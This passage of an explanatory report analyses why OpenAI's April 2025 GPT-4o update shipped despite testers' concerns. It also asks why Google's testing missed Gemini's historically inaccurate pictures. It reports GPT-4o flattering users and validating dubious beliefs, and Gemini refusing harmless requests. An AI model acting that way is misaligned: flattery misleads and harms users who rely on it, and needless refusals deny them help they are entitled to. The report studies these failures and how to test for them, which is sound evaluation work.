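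A reward model does not necessarily reproduce users' preferences at full strength. Sharma and colleagues also tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to confirm a dubious belief or take over a decision, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers barely changed the rate of harmful ones. The reward model therefore did little to screen out harmful answers, but it also lacked the clear preference for them that the raw thumbs data would suggest.

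### How people rate flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how people respond to sycophantic advice. The team first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 percent more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

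The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, with analysis plans registered in advance. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit disputes, then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot in this experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

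| Effect of sycophantic advice, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
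| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The live chat is the closest of the three to OpenAI's trial. Its participants rated sycophantic answers about half a point, or roughly a tenth, higher. If ratings follow a bell curve, the published confidence interval implies that a random user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the other about six times in ten. This preference is modest, but 800 people were enough to detect it, and a trial on ChatGPT could easily be larger. The effect on people's belief that they were in the right was more than twice as big, but OpenAI's trial measured only preference and could not detect it.

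Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Even careful raters can't report flattery that they don't notice.

These results probably overstate the advantage that flattery gave the April update. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. The higher ratings could therefore reflect pleasure at being supported, annoyance at being criticised, or both. OpenAI compared its update with the March version of GPT-4o, which was not very critical of users.

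In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

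The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, all about personal matters, and a control group had none. The sycophantic chatbot's users found the conversations more helpful than the neutral one's users did, and felt better after them. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating. If it holds up, a longer A/B test alone would not have revealed the problem to OpenAI. Users still rated the sycophantic chatbot higher after three weeks, and the researchers found the lower satisfaction only because they asked about life outside the chat.

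More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and the fourth was told to put accuracy first. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9 percent of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6 percent, and the most agreeable version 8.7 percent.

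Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version below the ordinary one, by 0.78 points out of five for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction. But the agreeable versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small advantage, and policy debates are less personal than quarrels with a partner. But Altman thought the March version of GPT-4o was already too sycophantic, so more flattery may have added little to the update's appeal. Better memory or better answers in science could account for part of the update's success in the A/B test. OpenAI has not published results that would separate these effects.

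### Do people simply like flattery?

If people simply liked flattery, they would favour the more agreeable answer whether or not the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested this in three public datasets of human choices between answers. An LLM judge rated each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The margin is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. A margin of zero means people had no overall preference for either.

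| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer preferred | Margin, in points | Margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
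| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are positive but small in all three datasets, and ties were the most common result in each. Much of the preference also appeared where agreement was appropriate, and people who prefer an answer that confirms a correct claim are not asking for flattery. For valid factual claims, the margins were 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

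The datasets disagree most about invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's insistence that a friend deserved cruel treatment. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred the more agreeable answer, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. The figure of 23.4 points is rough, since the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons and a category near that minimum could be off by more than ten points, but the contrast is still large. The researchers suggest that it may be due to how each project collected its choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for whatever they enjoy, whereas Community Alignment set out to study people's values, which may have led its annotators to judge more reflectively.

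Whether people prefer flattery therefore depends on what the conversation is about and what kind of judgement the rater is making. This doesn't help OpenAI much, because its trial resembled Chatbot Arena much more than Community Alignment. ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions and are asked only which answer they like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a model may overgeneralise from reasonable individual choices. If people mostly reward agreement when they are right, the model may still learn to agree with them even when they are wrong.

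People may also want different things from an agreeable answer, such as kindness or acceptance of their assumptions, and a thumbs-up doesn't record which one they liked. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of social sycophancy, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating and more indirect than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Perhaps many people want a kind reply and don't much mind if it questions their assumptions.

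Tone has its own effect on which answers users prefer. In the same month as the GPT-4o update, LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, published an analysis of its votes titled *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* In it, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of each chatbot's answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

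These win rates do not prove that cheerfulness wins votes, since better models may also be more cheerful. In a regression that included length and formatting, a very positive tone still helped, but its coefficient was 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. The labels also did not cover content, so an answer labeled cheerful could still disagree with the user. Still, the analysis suggests that the April update might have won some of its side-by-side comparisons through a warmer tone alone.

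Users' choices may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The example answers that developers choose may therefore matter more than users' tastes. These results don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in GPT-4o's case, because OpenAI added it to a model that was already in service, and what needs explaining there is why one version was so much more sycophantic than the last.

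### How an average hides the people who object

A new version can also win an A/B test even if a minority of users always reject it. Suppose 98 percent of users prefer the new version in 53 percent of comparisons, and the other 2 percent never prefer it. The new version wins 0.98 × 0.53, or about 51.9 percent, of all comparisons.

With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.16 points, so the lead of 1.9 points is about 12 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. A larger trial would make the developer more confident of the lead but would not reveal the 2 percent of users who always reject the new version. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, 2 percent of weekly users was 10 million people. In this example, that share could rise above 5 percent before the new version lost its lead.

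Looking at individual users has limited value because each makes few comparisons. A user from the satisfied majority has a 47 percent chance of rejecting the new version in any one comparison, and so about a 10 percent chance of rejecting it three times in a row. Roughly five in six of the users who reject it three times in a row would belong to the majority.

The people a flattering model harms may not dislike it. In simulations by Williams, Carroll and their colleagues, the chatbot gave its worst advice to the users who rated such advice highly. If real users behave the same way, those who are harmed raise the new version's average rating, and developers looking for dissatisfied users will miss them.

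### Why did the public react differently?

OpenAI has not explained why the users in its trial liked the update while so many people complained after the launch. Part of the reason is probably that the trial covered far fewer conversations. If a model produces an alarming reply once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of containing at least one, while a service with 100 million conversations would produce about 1,000. After launch, a screenshot of a single bad reply can reach millions of people. In a trial, the same reply adds at most one thumbs-down, or a thumbs-up if the user enjoyed it.

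The people who saw the screenshots were also reading praise for someone else, while users in the trial were reading replies to their own prompts. It is easier to see that a plan to sell excrement on a stick does not deserve $30,000 when the plan is someone else's. This explanation fits Schulman's remark about who writes the prompt and who judges the answer, but no one has tested it on the GPT-4o replies.

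The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues gives little support to the idea that users grew tired of the praise. Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as time went on, and kept finding it more helpful than other participants found the neutral one. But participants only talked about personal problems, about every other day. Someone who uses ChatGPT all day to edit documents might tire of the praise much sooner.

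Perhaps most users never turned against the update. Complaints on X were not a representative sample, since people who were content had little reason to post. Lambert suggested that the new version might have been a far better assistant for most interactions and failed only at personal reflection and debate. OpenAI has not said whether the thumbs ratings fell after the launch. If they stayed high, the A/B test had predicted them correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was treating them as a measure of whether the model was good for its users.

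## Why did the expert testers' concerns not stop the release?

OpenAI released the update despite its testers' concerns because it had no rule that let a complaint about the model's behaviour block a launch, and because the new model did better on nearly everything OpenAI could measure. It would probably have been worth waiting a day or two to find out what troubled the testers. The case for waiting is stronger the more often such testers are right, but OpenAI has not published how often that is.

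### What OpenAI admitted

Vibe checks are meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. At OpenAI, experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well did these checks, and the company acknowledged that the work involved "judgment and taste".

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI said some expert testers had indicated that the April model "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the users who tried the model had responded well. In the post, it conceded that this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

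OpenAI qualified its admission by saying that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. By this account, the people who approved the launch had heard only a vague complaint.

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries published a fuller account in the New York Times in November 2025. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously for fear of losing their jobs. According to the article, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. OpenAI then gave the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations to some users in A/B tests.

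Four employees said that users preferred the answers from HH, the version that OpenAI went on to release, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. This focus was fairly new at OpenAI. Turley recalled that when the company began tracking usage closely in early 2023, colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

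Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check next. OpenAI released HH even though the team had concerns. One member said that HH had felt off to them. The model was too eager to keep the conversation going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. The team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its members can't have objected simply because they disliked friendly chatbots.

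Company leaders had already seen a warning sign. In March, Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone connected the emails with the testers' complaint a few weeks later.

OpenAI described GG, the March version that replaced HH, as "more balanced", although Altman thought it was also too sycophantic. The company kept GG, again accepting some flattery in return for measurable improvements, because an older version would have lacked its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

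### Can both accounts be true?

The two accounts mostly fit together. In both, testers thought HH felt off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI listed usage patterns among its A/B measures, so the higher rate of daily return could have been one of the "positive signals" it mentioned. Over-the-top language is also a fault of tone and style, so a tester could have reported it as such while colleagues on Slack called it sycophancy. OpenAI may not have counted a Slack discussion as part of its hands-on testing.

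The order of the checks is less clear. OpenAI's post lists expert testing before A/B testing, while the Times places the vibe check after A/B testing. Staff may have tried the candidates at several points. If Model Behavior gave its verdict last, it would have been objecting to a version that had already beaten the other candidates in A/B testing, and its objection would have been harder to argue.

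The accounts conflict most over how specific the warning was. A team that sets up a channel to discuss sycophancy has identified the problem, but OpenAI described only a feeling that something was slightly wrong. The discussion may never have reached whoever approved the launch, or it may have reached them and OpenAI's post understated what they knew. Neither account names the people who made the decision or gives the number of testers who objected.

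OpenAI had a reason to describe the warnings as vague, because ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse. The employees were looking back after seven months and may have remembered their concerns as clearer than they were. The Slack channel is still fairly well supported, since three employees described it. Its messages would show how clear the concerns were, and some may become public. In June 2026, investigators demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged and details about ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

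How specific the testers' concerns were matters for judging the decision to release, because a specific complaint is much easier to check. Testers who suspect excessive praise can give the old and new versions a few dozen ordinary requests and compare the answers. If they know only that something feels wrong, they first have to work out what to look for.

### Why the measurements prevailed

Only a failed safety evaluation could block the launch, so the testers had to persuade the company to hold back a model that had passed everything else. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

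Lambert was more sympathetic. A developer may look at something like hundreds of signals before a release and can easily believe that so many cover everything important. Researchers also build their careers on improving measurable scores, so acting on a gut feeling seems risky to them. Models that feel odd are also common. Many programmers thought Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was worse than its predecessor because it behaved strangely, but the problems were minor. A tester can spend a long time with such a model and still be unable to say whether something is wrong or what it is.

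A general bias towards numbers may also have weakened the testers' case. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang et al., 2024) describes experiments in which people chose between options that each had a different advantage, such as one employee who was more likely to be promoted and another who was more likely to stay. The researchers randomly varied which quality they presented as a number and which in words or pictures. People shifted towards whichever option was better on the numerical quality, even in hiring tasks and charitable donations with real money at stake, partly because they found numbers easier to compare. OpenAI's staff also had to weigh numbers against a feeling, though no one has shown that this bias affected them.

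The effect of commercial pressure is harder to judge. Lambert rejected the idea that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, and reported that people who train model behaviour at leading laboratories were not thinking about user retention. But according to the Times, the product team was watching how often users came back. Both accounts can be true, because a company can train several candidate models without regard to retention and then choose the one that brings users back most often.

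### What was the objection worth?

The testers' unease was weak evidence, but weak evidence can justify a delay when a mistake would do serious harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 percent of updates are seriously bad, and that expert testers object to 60 percent of the bad ones and 15 percent of the good ones.

If 100 out of 2,000 updates are bad, and the testers object to 60 of those and to 285 of the 1,900 good ones, then 60 of their 345 objections, or about 17 percent, are to bad updates. About five out of six objections are false alarms, but an update the testers object to is still more than three times as likely to be bad as the average update.

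Whether to hold the update back depends on how much harm a bad release does compared with delaying a good one. If OpenAI delays all 345 updates, it avoids 60 bad releases and needlessly delays 285 good ones. Delaying them all is worthwhile if a bad release does more than 4.75 times (285/60) as much harm as delaying a good update. This assumes that OpenAI uses the delay to find the fault. If it found only half of the faults, a bad release would have to be twice as harmful to justify the same policy.

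| Assumptions | Chance that the update is bad after an objection | How many times the cost of a delay a bad release must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 17% | 4.7 |
| Testers object to 30% of good updates | 10% | 9.5 |
| Testers object to 60% of good updates, so their objections carry no information | 5% | 19 |
| 1% of updates are bad | 4% | 25 |
| 20% of updates are bad | 50% | 1 |

The share of bad updates matters a great deal, and OpenAI had little data to estimate it from. It withdrew one of its five major updates to GPT-4o, or 20 percent, but five is far too few for a reliable estimate, and the five include the update whose quality it was trying to predict. The four earlier updates, including GG, should not have been very reassuring either, because if one update in five were bad, a developer would still see four good ones in a row 41 percent of the time.

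The number of testers who objected matters too. If two testers with these error rates object independently, the chance that the update is bad rises to about 46 percent. If the second objects only because they heard the first complain, it stays at 17 percent. Members of one team who discuss a model on Slack are not independent, so several complaints from Model Behavior were probably stronger evidence than one, but much weaker than the same number from people who had not spoken to each other.

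### Why good trial results should not have settled it

OpenAI treated the A/B test as a reason to discount the testers' objection. This would be sensible for many faults. Suppose that good updates do well with users 80 percent of the time, while updates with ordinary faults, such as being slow or confused, do well only 20 percent of the time. Of the 345 updates that testers objected to, 228 good ones and 12 bad ones would do well in the A/B test. The chance that an update is bad, if it does well despite an objection, falls to 12/240, or 5 percent, the same as before anyone objected.

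But users often enjoy flattery. If overly flattering updates also do well 80 percent of the time, 48 of the 60 bad updates pass the trial along with the 228 good ones, and the chance that a passing update is bad stays at 17 percent. If flattery helps so much that the bad updates do well 90 percent of the time, a good result slightly raises that chance, to 19 percent.

This is also why it matters what the testers told the company. If they said that HH validated users too much, a good result in a trial that rewarded validation did not address their concern. If they said only that it felt off, the fault might have been flattery or something users would dislike. If half of the bad updates are of each kind, a good trial result lowers the chance that an update is bad from 17 to about 12 percent, so even a vague objection would have kept more than half of its weight.

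OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose HH from several candidates, which made a good result even less informative. If five equally useful candidates had approval scores that differed only by chance, each would come first 20 percent of the time. If one was much more flattering and this added one standard deviation to its score, it would come first about 49 percent of the time. Trying more versions and keeping the most popular can therefore make an overly flattering release more likely, and supporters of the release will always have good trial results to show doubtful colleagues.

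Lambert quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right. Bezos said the company has usually collected its data correctly but measured the wrong thing, an explanation that fits the A/B test well. This does not mean anecdotes are usually right about chatbots, because, as Lambert says, models often feel strange without having a serious fault.

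### How reliable are expert impressions?

The calculation depends on testers objecting to bad updates much more often than to good ones. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman questioned whether experts' judgements of a model's personality are stable, and whether they reveal much about the risk of release. Hullman accepted that experts may detect subtle changes better than benchmarks or crowds do. But people's ideas of appropriate behaviour are partly personal and shift as they learn what models can do. It is also hard to judge whether a small change in manner is bad without knowing how people will use the model, and they use ChatGPT for almost everything.

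Later studies partly support this doubt, mainly when raters judge how serious a fault is. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, raters agreed moderately on whether an answer was sycophantic but poorly on how sycophantic it was. Their average agreement on a five-point scale of sycophancy was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The trained raters in *FIGS* (2026) gave a conversation the same severity score only just over half the time, but their scores for sycophancy were within one point of each other on a four-point scale 92 percent of the time.

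A written standard can help people agree on what counts as sycophancy. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators used a rubric to classify 48 interactions as sycophantic, not sycophantic or indeterminate, and pairs of them agreed 86 percent of the time on average. Their agreement is more meaningful because they did not discuss the cases until they had finished. But two of the three co-wrote the paper, so outsiders might agree less.

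Experts can disagree even when they use the same rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers about mental health on eight factors, after calibrating their use of a shared rubric. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous. Interviews suggested that they held different views of good care, and some were consistently stricter than others, so averaging more ratings would not remove the disagreement.

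By contrast, six clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reached an agreement of 0.77 when judging how chatbots handled suicide risk. They sorted each aspect of a conversation into categories such as "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The two studies used different statistics and material, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the second shows that experts can agree on sensitive conversations. Its concrete categories may be part of the reason.

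None of these studies quite matches OpenAI's vibe check. Its testers compared a new model with one they already knew well, which is probably easier than scoring isolated answers. They also only had to notice that something needed investigating. Psychiatrists who disagree about the best reply to a suicidal person might well agree that a new model's replies are worse than the old one's.

The choice of testers and prompts can also affect the verdict. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed 51 people, most of them technical, and 86 percent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The team then had language models judge answers to coding problems on behalf of imaginary users. For a beginner, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in only 9 percent of comparisons on the original problems, but in 94 percent after GPT-5.1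 had rewritten the problems to suit a beginner. The trends were mostly similar when a different model did the rewriting, and neutral rewording made almost no difference. A check against human judges was inconclusive for the rewritten problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

OpenAI's model designers were unusual users. Lambert suggests that people at leading laboratories can miss problems in the default model because they often use carefully written prompts or special versions. A designer who asks for help with code may find the assistant slightly gushing, while someone in the middle of a breakdown may see it as an ally. So the testers' impression that HH was only "slightly" off may have been sincere but a poor guide to the harm it could do.

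Hullman's doubts are a good reason not to treat an expert's impression as a measurement of risk, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because an objection is useful if testers raise it even somewhat more often for bad models than for good ones. OpenAI could estimate how much more often they do by giving them both sound and deliberately flawed versions without saying which are which.

### Does a fault that lasted four days justify more caution?

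One defense of OpenAI's decision is that the company corrected the mistake within days. It also warned that its evaluations would never catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. If a bad update lasts only a few days, frequent delays could be worse for users than an occasional failure.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on its length. Suppose a bad update does harm for four days before the company withdraws it, and each day of delay deprives users of one day's benefit from a good update. With the original error rates, a two-week delay is worthwhile only if a day of the bad update does more than about 17 times as much harm as a day of the improvement does good. For a two-day delay, the figure is about 2.4. This is a strong argument against holding a model back for weeks because a few people dislike its tone, but a much weaker one against spending two days finding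 out why.

A company can also reverse a release quickly only if the fault is obvious. HH flattered people so crudely that they posted the results as jokes. GG's milder flattery caused no comparable outcry, and OpenAI put GG back into service. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not attribute these cases to HH, which was available only briefly, and it is not clear how many were caused by flattery. But some of the people had talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months, and a company can't count on the public to expose harm that develops so slowly within days of a release.

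In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz proposed giving the testers a veto. If they collectively thought a model felt wrong, OpenAI would have to find out why and persuade them before launching. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had since promised to let qualitative concerns block a release, which amounts to a form of this veto. With the error rates assumed above, testers would still let 40 percent of bad updates through, and most of their objections would be false alarms. But they would object to only about one update in six, so at five major updates a year, OpenAI would have to stop and investigate about once a year.

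## Why did Google's testing miss Gemini's inaccurate pictures?

Google's testers probably checked whether Gemini showed a range of people when a prompt didn't specify who should appear, but rarely or never tested prompts that called for particular kinds of people. This is an inference, because Google hasn't published an account of its testing comparable to OpenAI's. There is also no public evidence that an A/B test played a part.

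### What Google said about its testing

Google wrote in its launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, that it tried to limit violent, offensive and sexually explicit content and filtered out pictures of named people. It did not mention historical accuracy. A launch post is advertising, so the omission proves little, but the safeguards address the same problems that Raghavan later said Google had tuned Gemini to avoid.

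After the pause, Google's executives said very little about testing. Raghavan described the fault but didn't explain why nobody caught it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, didn't explain this either. He told a conference in Barcelona that the variety was a well-intended feature that Google had applied "too bluntly" (Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024)). Brin's remark about "not thorough testing" was the most direct admission, but he made it in an informal talk and did not elaborate.

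*Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) includes the full memo that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent to staff on 27 February 2024. Pichai promised "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", as well as structural changes and new product guidelines. He was presumably unhappy with the existing launch processes, but he did not say which tests Google had run.

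### What unnamed insiders said

Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) retells an investigation by Wired. According to one unnamed former employee, staff who tried an unfiltered version of the image generator before its release found that the prompt "rapist", for example, tended to produce dark-skinned people. The staff asked for more time to fix the generator and urged the product team to block pictures of people altogether.

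If this is true, Google got a warning about the opposite fault. Testers worried about racist stereotypes would have seen a version that varied the people in every picture as an improvement. Blocking pictures of people would also have happened to prevent the later embarrassment.

Other anonymous claims, all second-hand, are that Google rushed. Android Authority also repeats Wired's report that Google shortened its usual safety review for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, and overruled requests to delay the launch. Google replied that no team with a say in the launch had recommended against it. Benzinga's *Google's Push To Hurry Up Was The Culprit Behind Gemini's Image Mess*, a partly machine-written summary of a report in The Verge, blames the testing failure on a rush to ship. Haste could plausibly explain thin testing, but it doesn't explain why testing missed this particular fault.

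### How a test can reward the mistake

Raghavan's examples suggest a more specific explanation, which depends on the type of prompt. Open prompts, such as "someone walking a dog", leave the person's ethnicity to the model. Fixed prompts determine it by naming a group or a historical setting.

Suppose a test set has three prompts of each kind, and a system returns four pictures per prompt. An open prompt passes if the four pictures show a range of people, and a fixed prompt passes if all four show people who fit the description. The table compares three imaginary systems. The first draws white people unless the prompt specifies otherwise, the second varies ethnicity for every prompt, and the third varies it only for open prompts.

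| Prompt | Kind | Never varies | Always varies | Varies where there is room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | Open | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Football players | Open | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A productive person | Open | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A Black teacher in a classroom | Fixed | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | Fixed | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| A German soldier in 1943 | Fixed | Pass | Fail | Pass |

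A team that uses only the open prompts will see the score rise from zero to three out of three when it switches from the first system to the second, but it couldn't distinguish the second system from the third. Adding the fixed prompts reveals what the switch made worse, but only if the team scores the two sets separately, because the first two systems both score three out of six overall. With 90 open prompts and 10 fixed ones, the switch would raise the total from 10 to 90 percent even though the second system would fail every fixed prompt.

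Finding the fault would have taken little testing. Gemini sometimes got historical prompts right, as when it gave Robertson white Founding Fathers. But even if it failed on only one in four, a tester who tried 20 would have had a 99.7 percent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.75²⁰). So bad luck is a poor explanation if Google tried even a couple of dozen such prompts.

Other explanations are possible. Testers may have seen such pictures and not counted them as errors, or reported them without anyone acting on the reports. Google may also have tested its image model, Imagen 2, without the rest of the Gemini app. Albergotti understood that the fault was in the guardrails on top of the models, and a test of the model alone would miss a fault there. The behaviour may also have changed after the tests. Raghavan wrote that Gemini became too cautious "over time", which might explain some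 of the refusals but doesn't obviously explain the pictures of soldiers. The simplest explanation is that testers didn't try the prompts that produced the inaccurate pictures, which fits both Brin's remark and Raghavan's.

### Why historical prompts need their own tests

A test set with prompts that name an ethnicity could still miss the inaccurate pictures of German soldiers, depending on how Google varied the people it showed. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell guessed in the Anchorage Daily News (2024) that Google might, for example, have generated ten pictures for each prompt and ranked those of people with darker skin higher, so that a user who saw only four would mostly see those. If the ranking didn't depend on the prompt, it would favor darker skin for both a German soldier and a dog walker.

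OpenAI had used a similar technique on its own image tool since July 2022, for requests that included a person but did not specify race or gender. A condition like this exempts a request for a white veterinarian but not one for "a German soldier in 1943," which implies who is likely to appear without naming a race.

Historical prompts are also harder to grade. Two Black men, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, sat in the US Senate in the 1870s, so a grader shouldn't reject a picture of a nineteenth-century senator just because the senator is Black. Showing the senator as a woman, though, is an error. A good answer key has to record which groups took part and which was the majority.

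### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a key in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, a few months after the Gemini episode. It has 756 test cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part in it. The researchers used GPT-4o to label which races or genders were present and which was dominant, based on Wikipedia passages. Two annotators checked 130 cases and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

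The researchers asked two image models, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion 2.0, to draw the participants. They then repeated the request with an added instruction that either called for people from diverse racial or gender groups or raised the possibility that anyone could have the role, whatever their gender, skin colour or race. A classifier found the faces in each picture and sorted them into seven racial categories. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate pictures of people.

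The table shows DALL-E 3's results for race. The middle column is the share of the seven categories that the model handled correctly, either by showing a group that took part or by leaving out one that did not. The last column converts the researchers' measure of surplus diversity into a number of racial groups per picture.

| Prompt to DALL-E 3 | Racial categories handled correctly | Surplus racial groups per picture |
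|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Plus "diverse groups" instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Plus "anyone can have the role" instruction | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| "Diverse groups" instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Anyone can have the role" instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 |

DALL-E 3 got about four and a half of the seven categories right with the plain request and about four with either diversity instruction. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7 percent to 60.8 or 58.6 percent, depending on the instruction. The differences between scores are more reliable than the scores themselves, because the classifier guesses race from an invented face and its mistakes lower the scores for the plain request too.

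Averages don't show how often the instruction made pictures less accurate. In 54.7 percent of the race cases, DALL-E 3's pictures became more diverse after the instruction, and in 63.8 percent of those cases they also became less accurate. Both changes occurred in slightly more than a third of all the race cases, so a developer who compared pictures with and without the instruction would have found examples quickly.

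Overall, Wan and colleagues report an 11.03 percent loss of accuracy and a 181.66 percent increase in divergence from the true level of diversity. The second figure equals the average of two increases for DALL-E 3, 57 percent for race and 307 percent for gender, and the gender increase is so large partly because the starting value was very low. One of DALL-E 3's gender rows is also identical to Stable Diffusion's, which looks like a copying error. The results for race are safer to rely on.

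The researchers also tried to restore accuracy by having a language model reason step by step before DALL-E 3 drew the picture. This recovered much of the lost accuracy on race, but it was unreliable. The language model's output sometimes correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, then gave a plan for changing this. Supplying facts from Wikipedia worked better and made the pictures more accurate than those from the plain request. So asking for variety need not reduce accuracy. But the benchmark contains only historical prompts, so the results don't show whether the repaired system would still draw a range of people walking dogs.

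### Testing for refusals of harmless prompts

Gemini's other fault, refusing harmless requests, needs a separate test. Testers who grade only finished pictures will never see a refusal.

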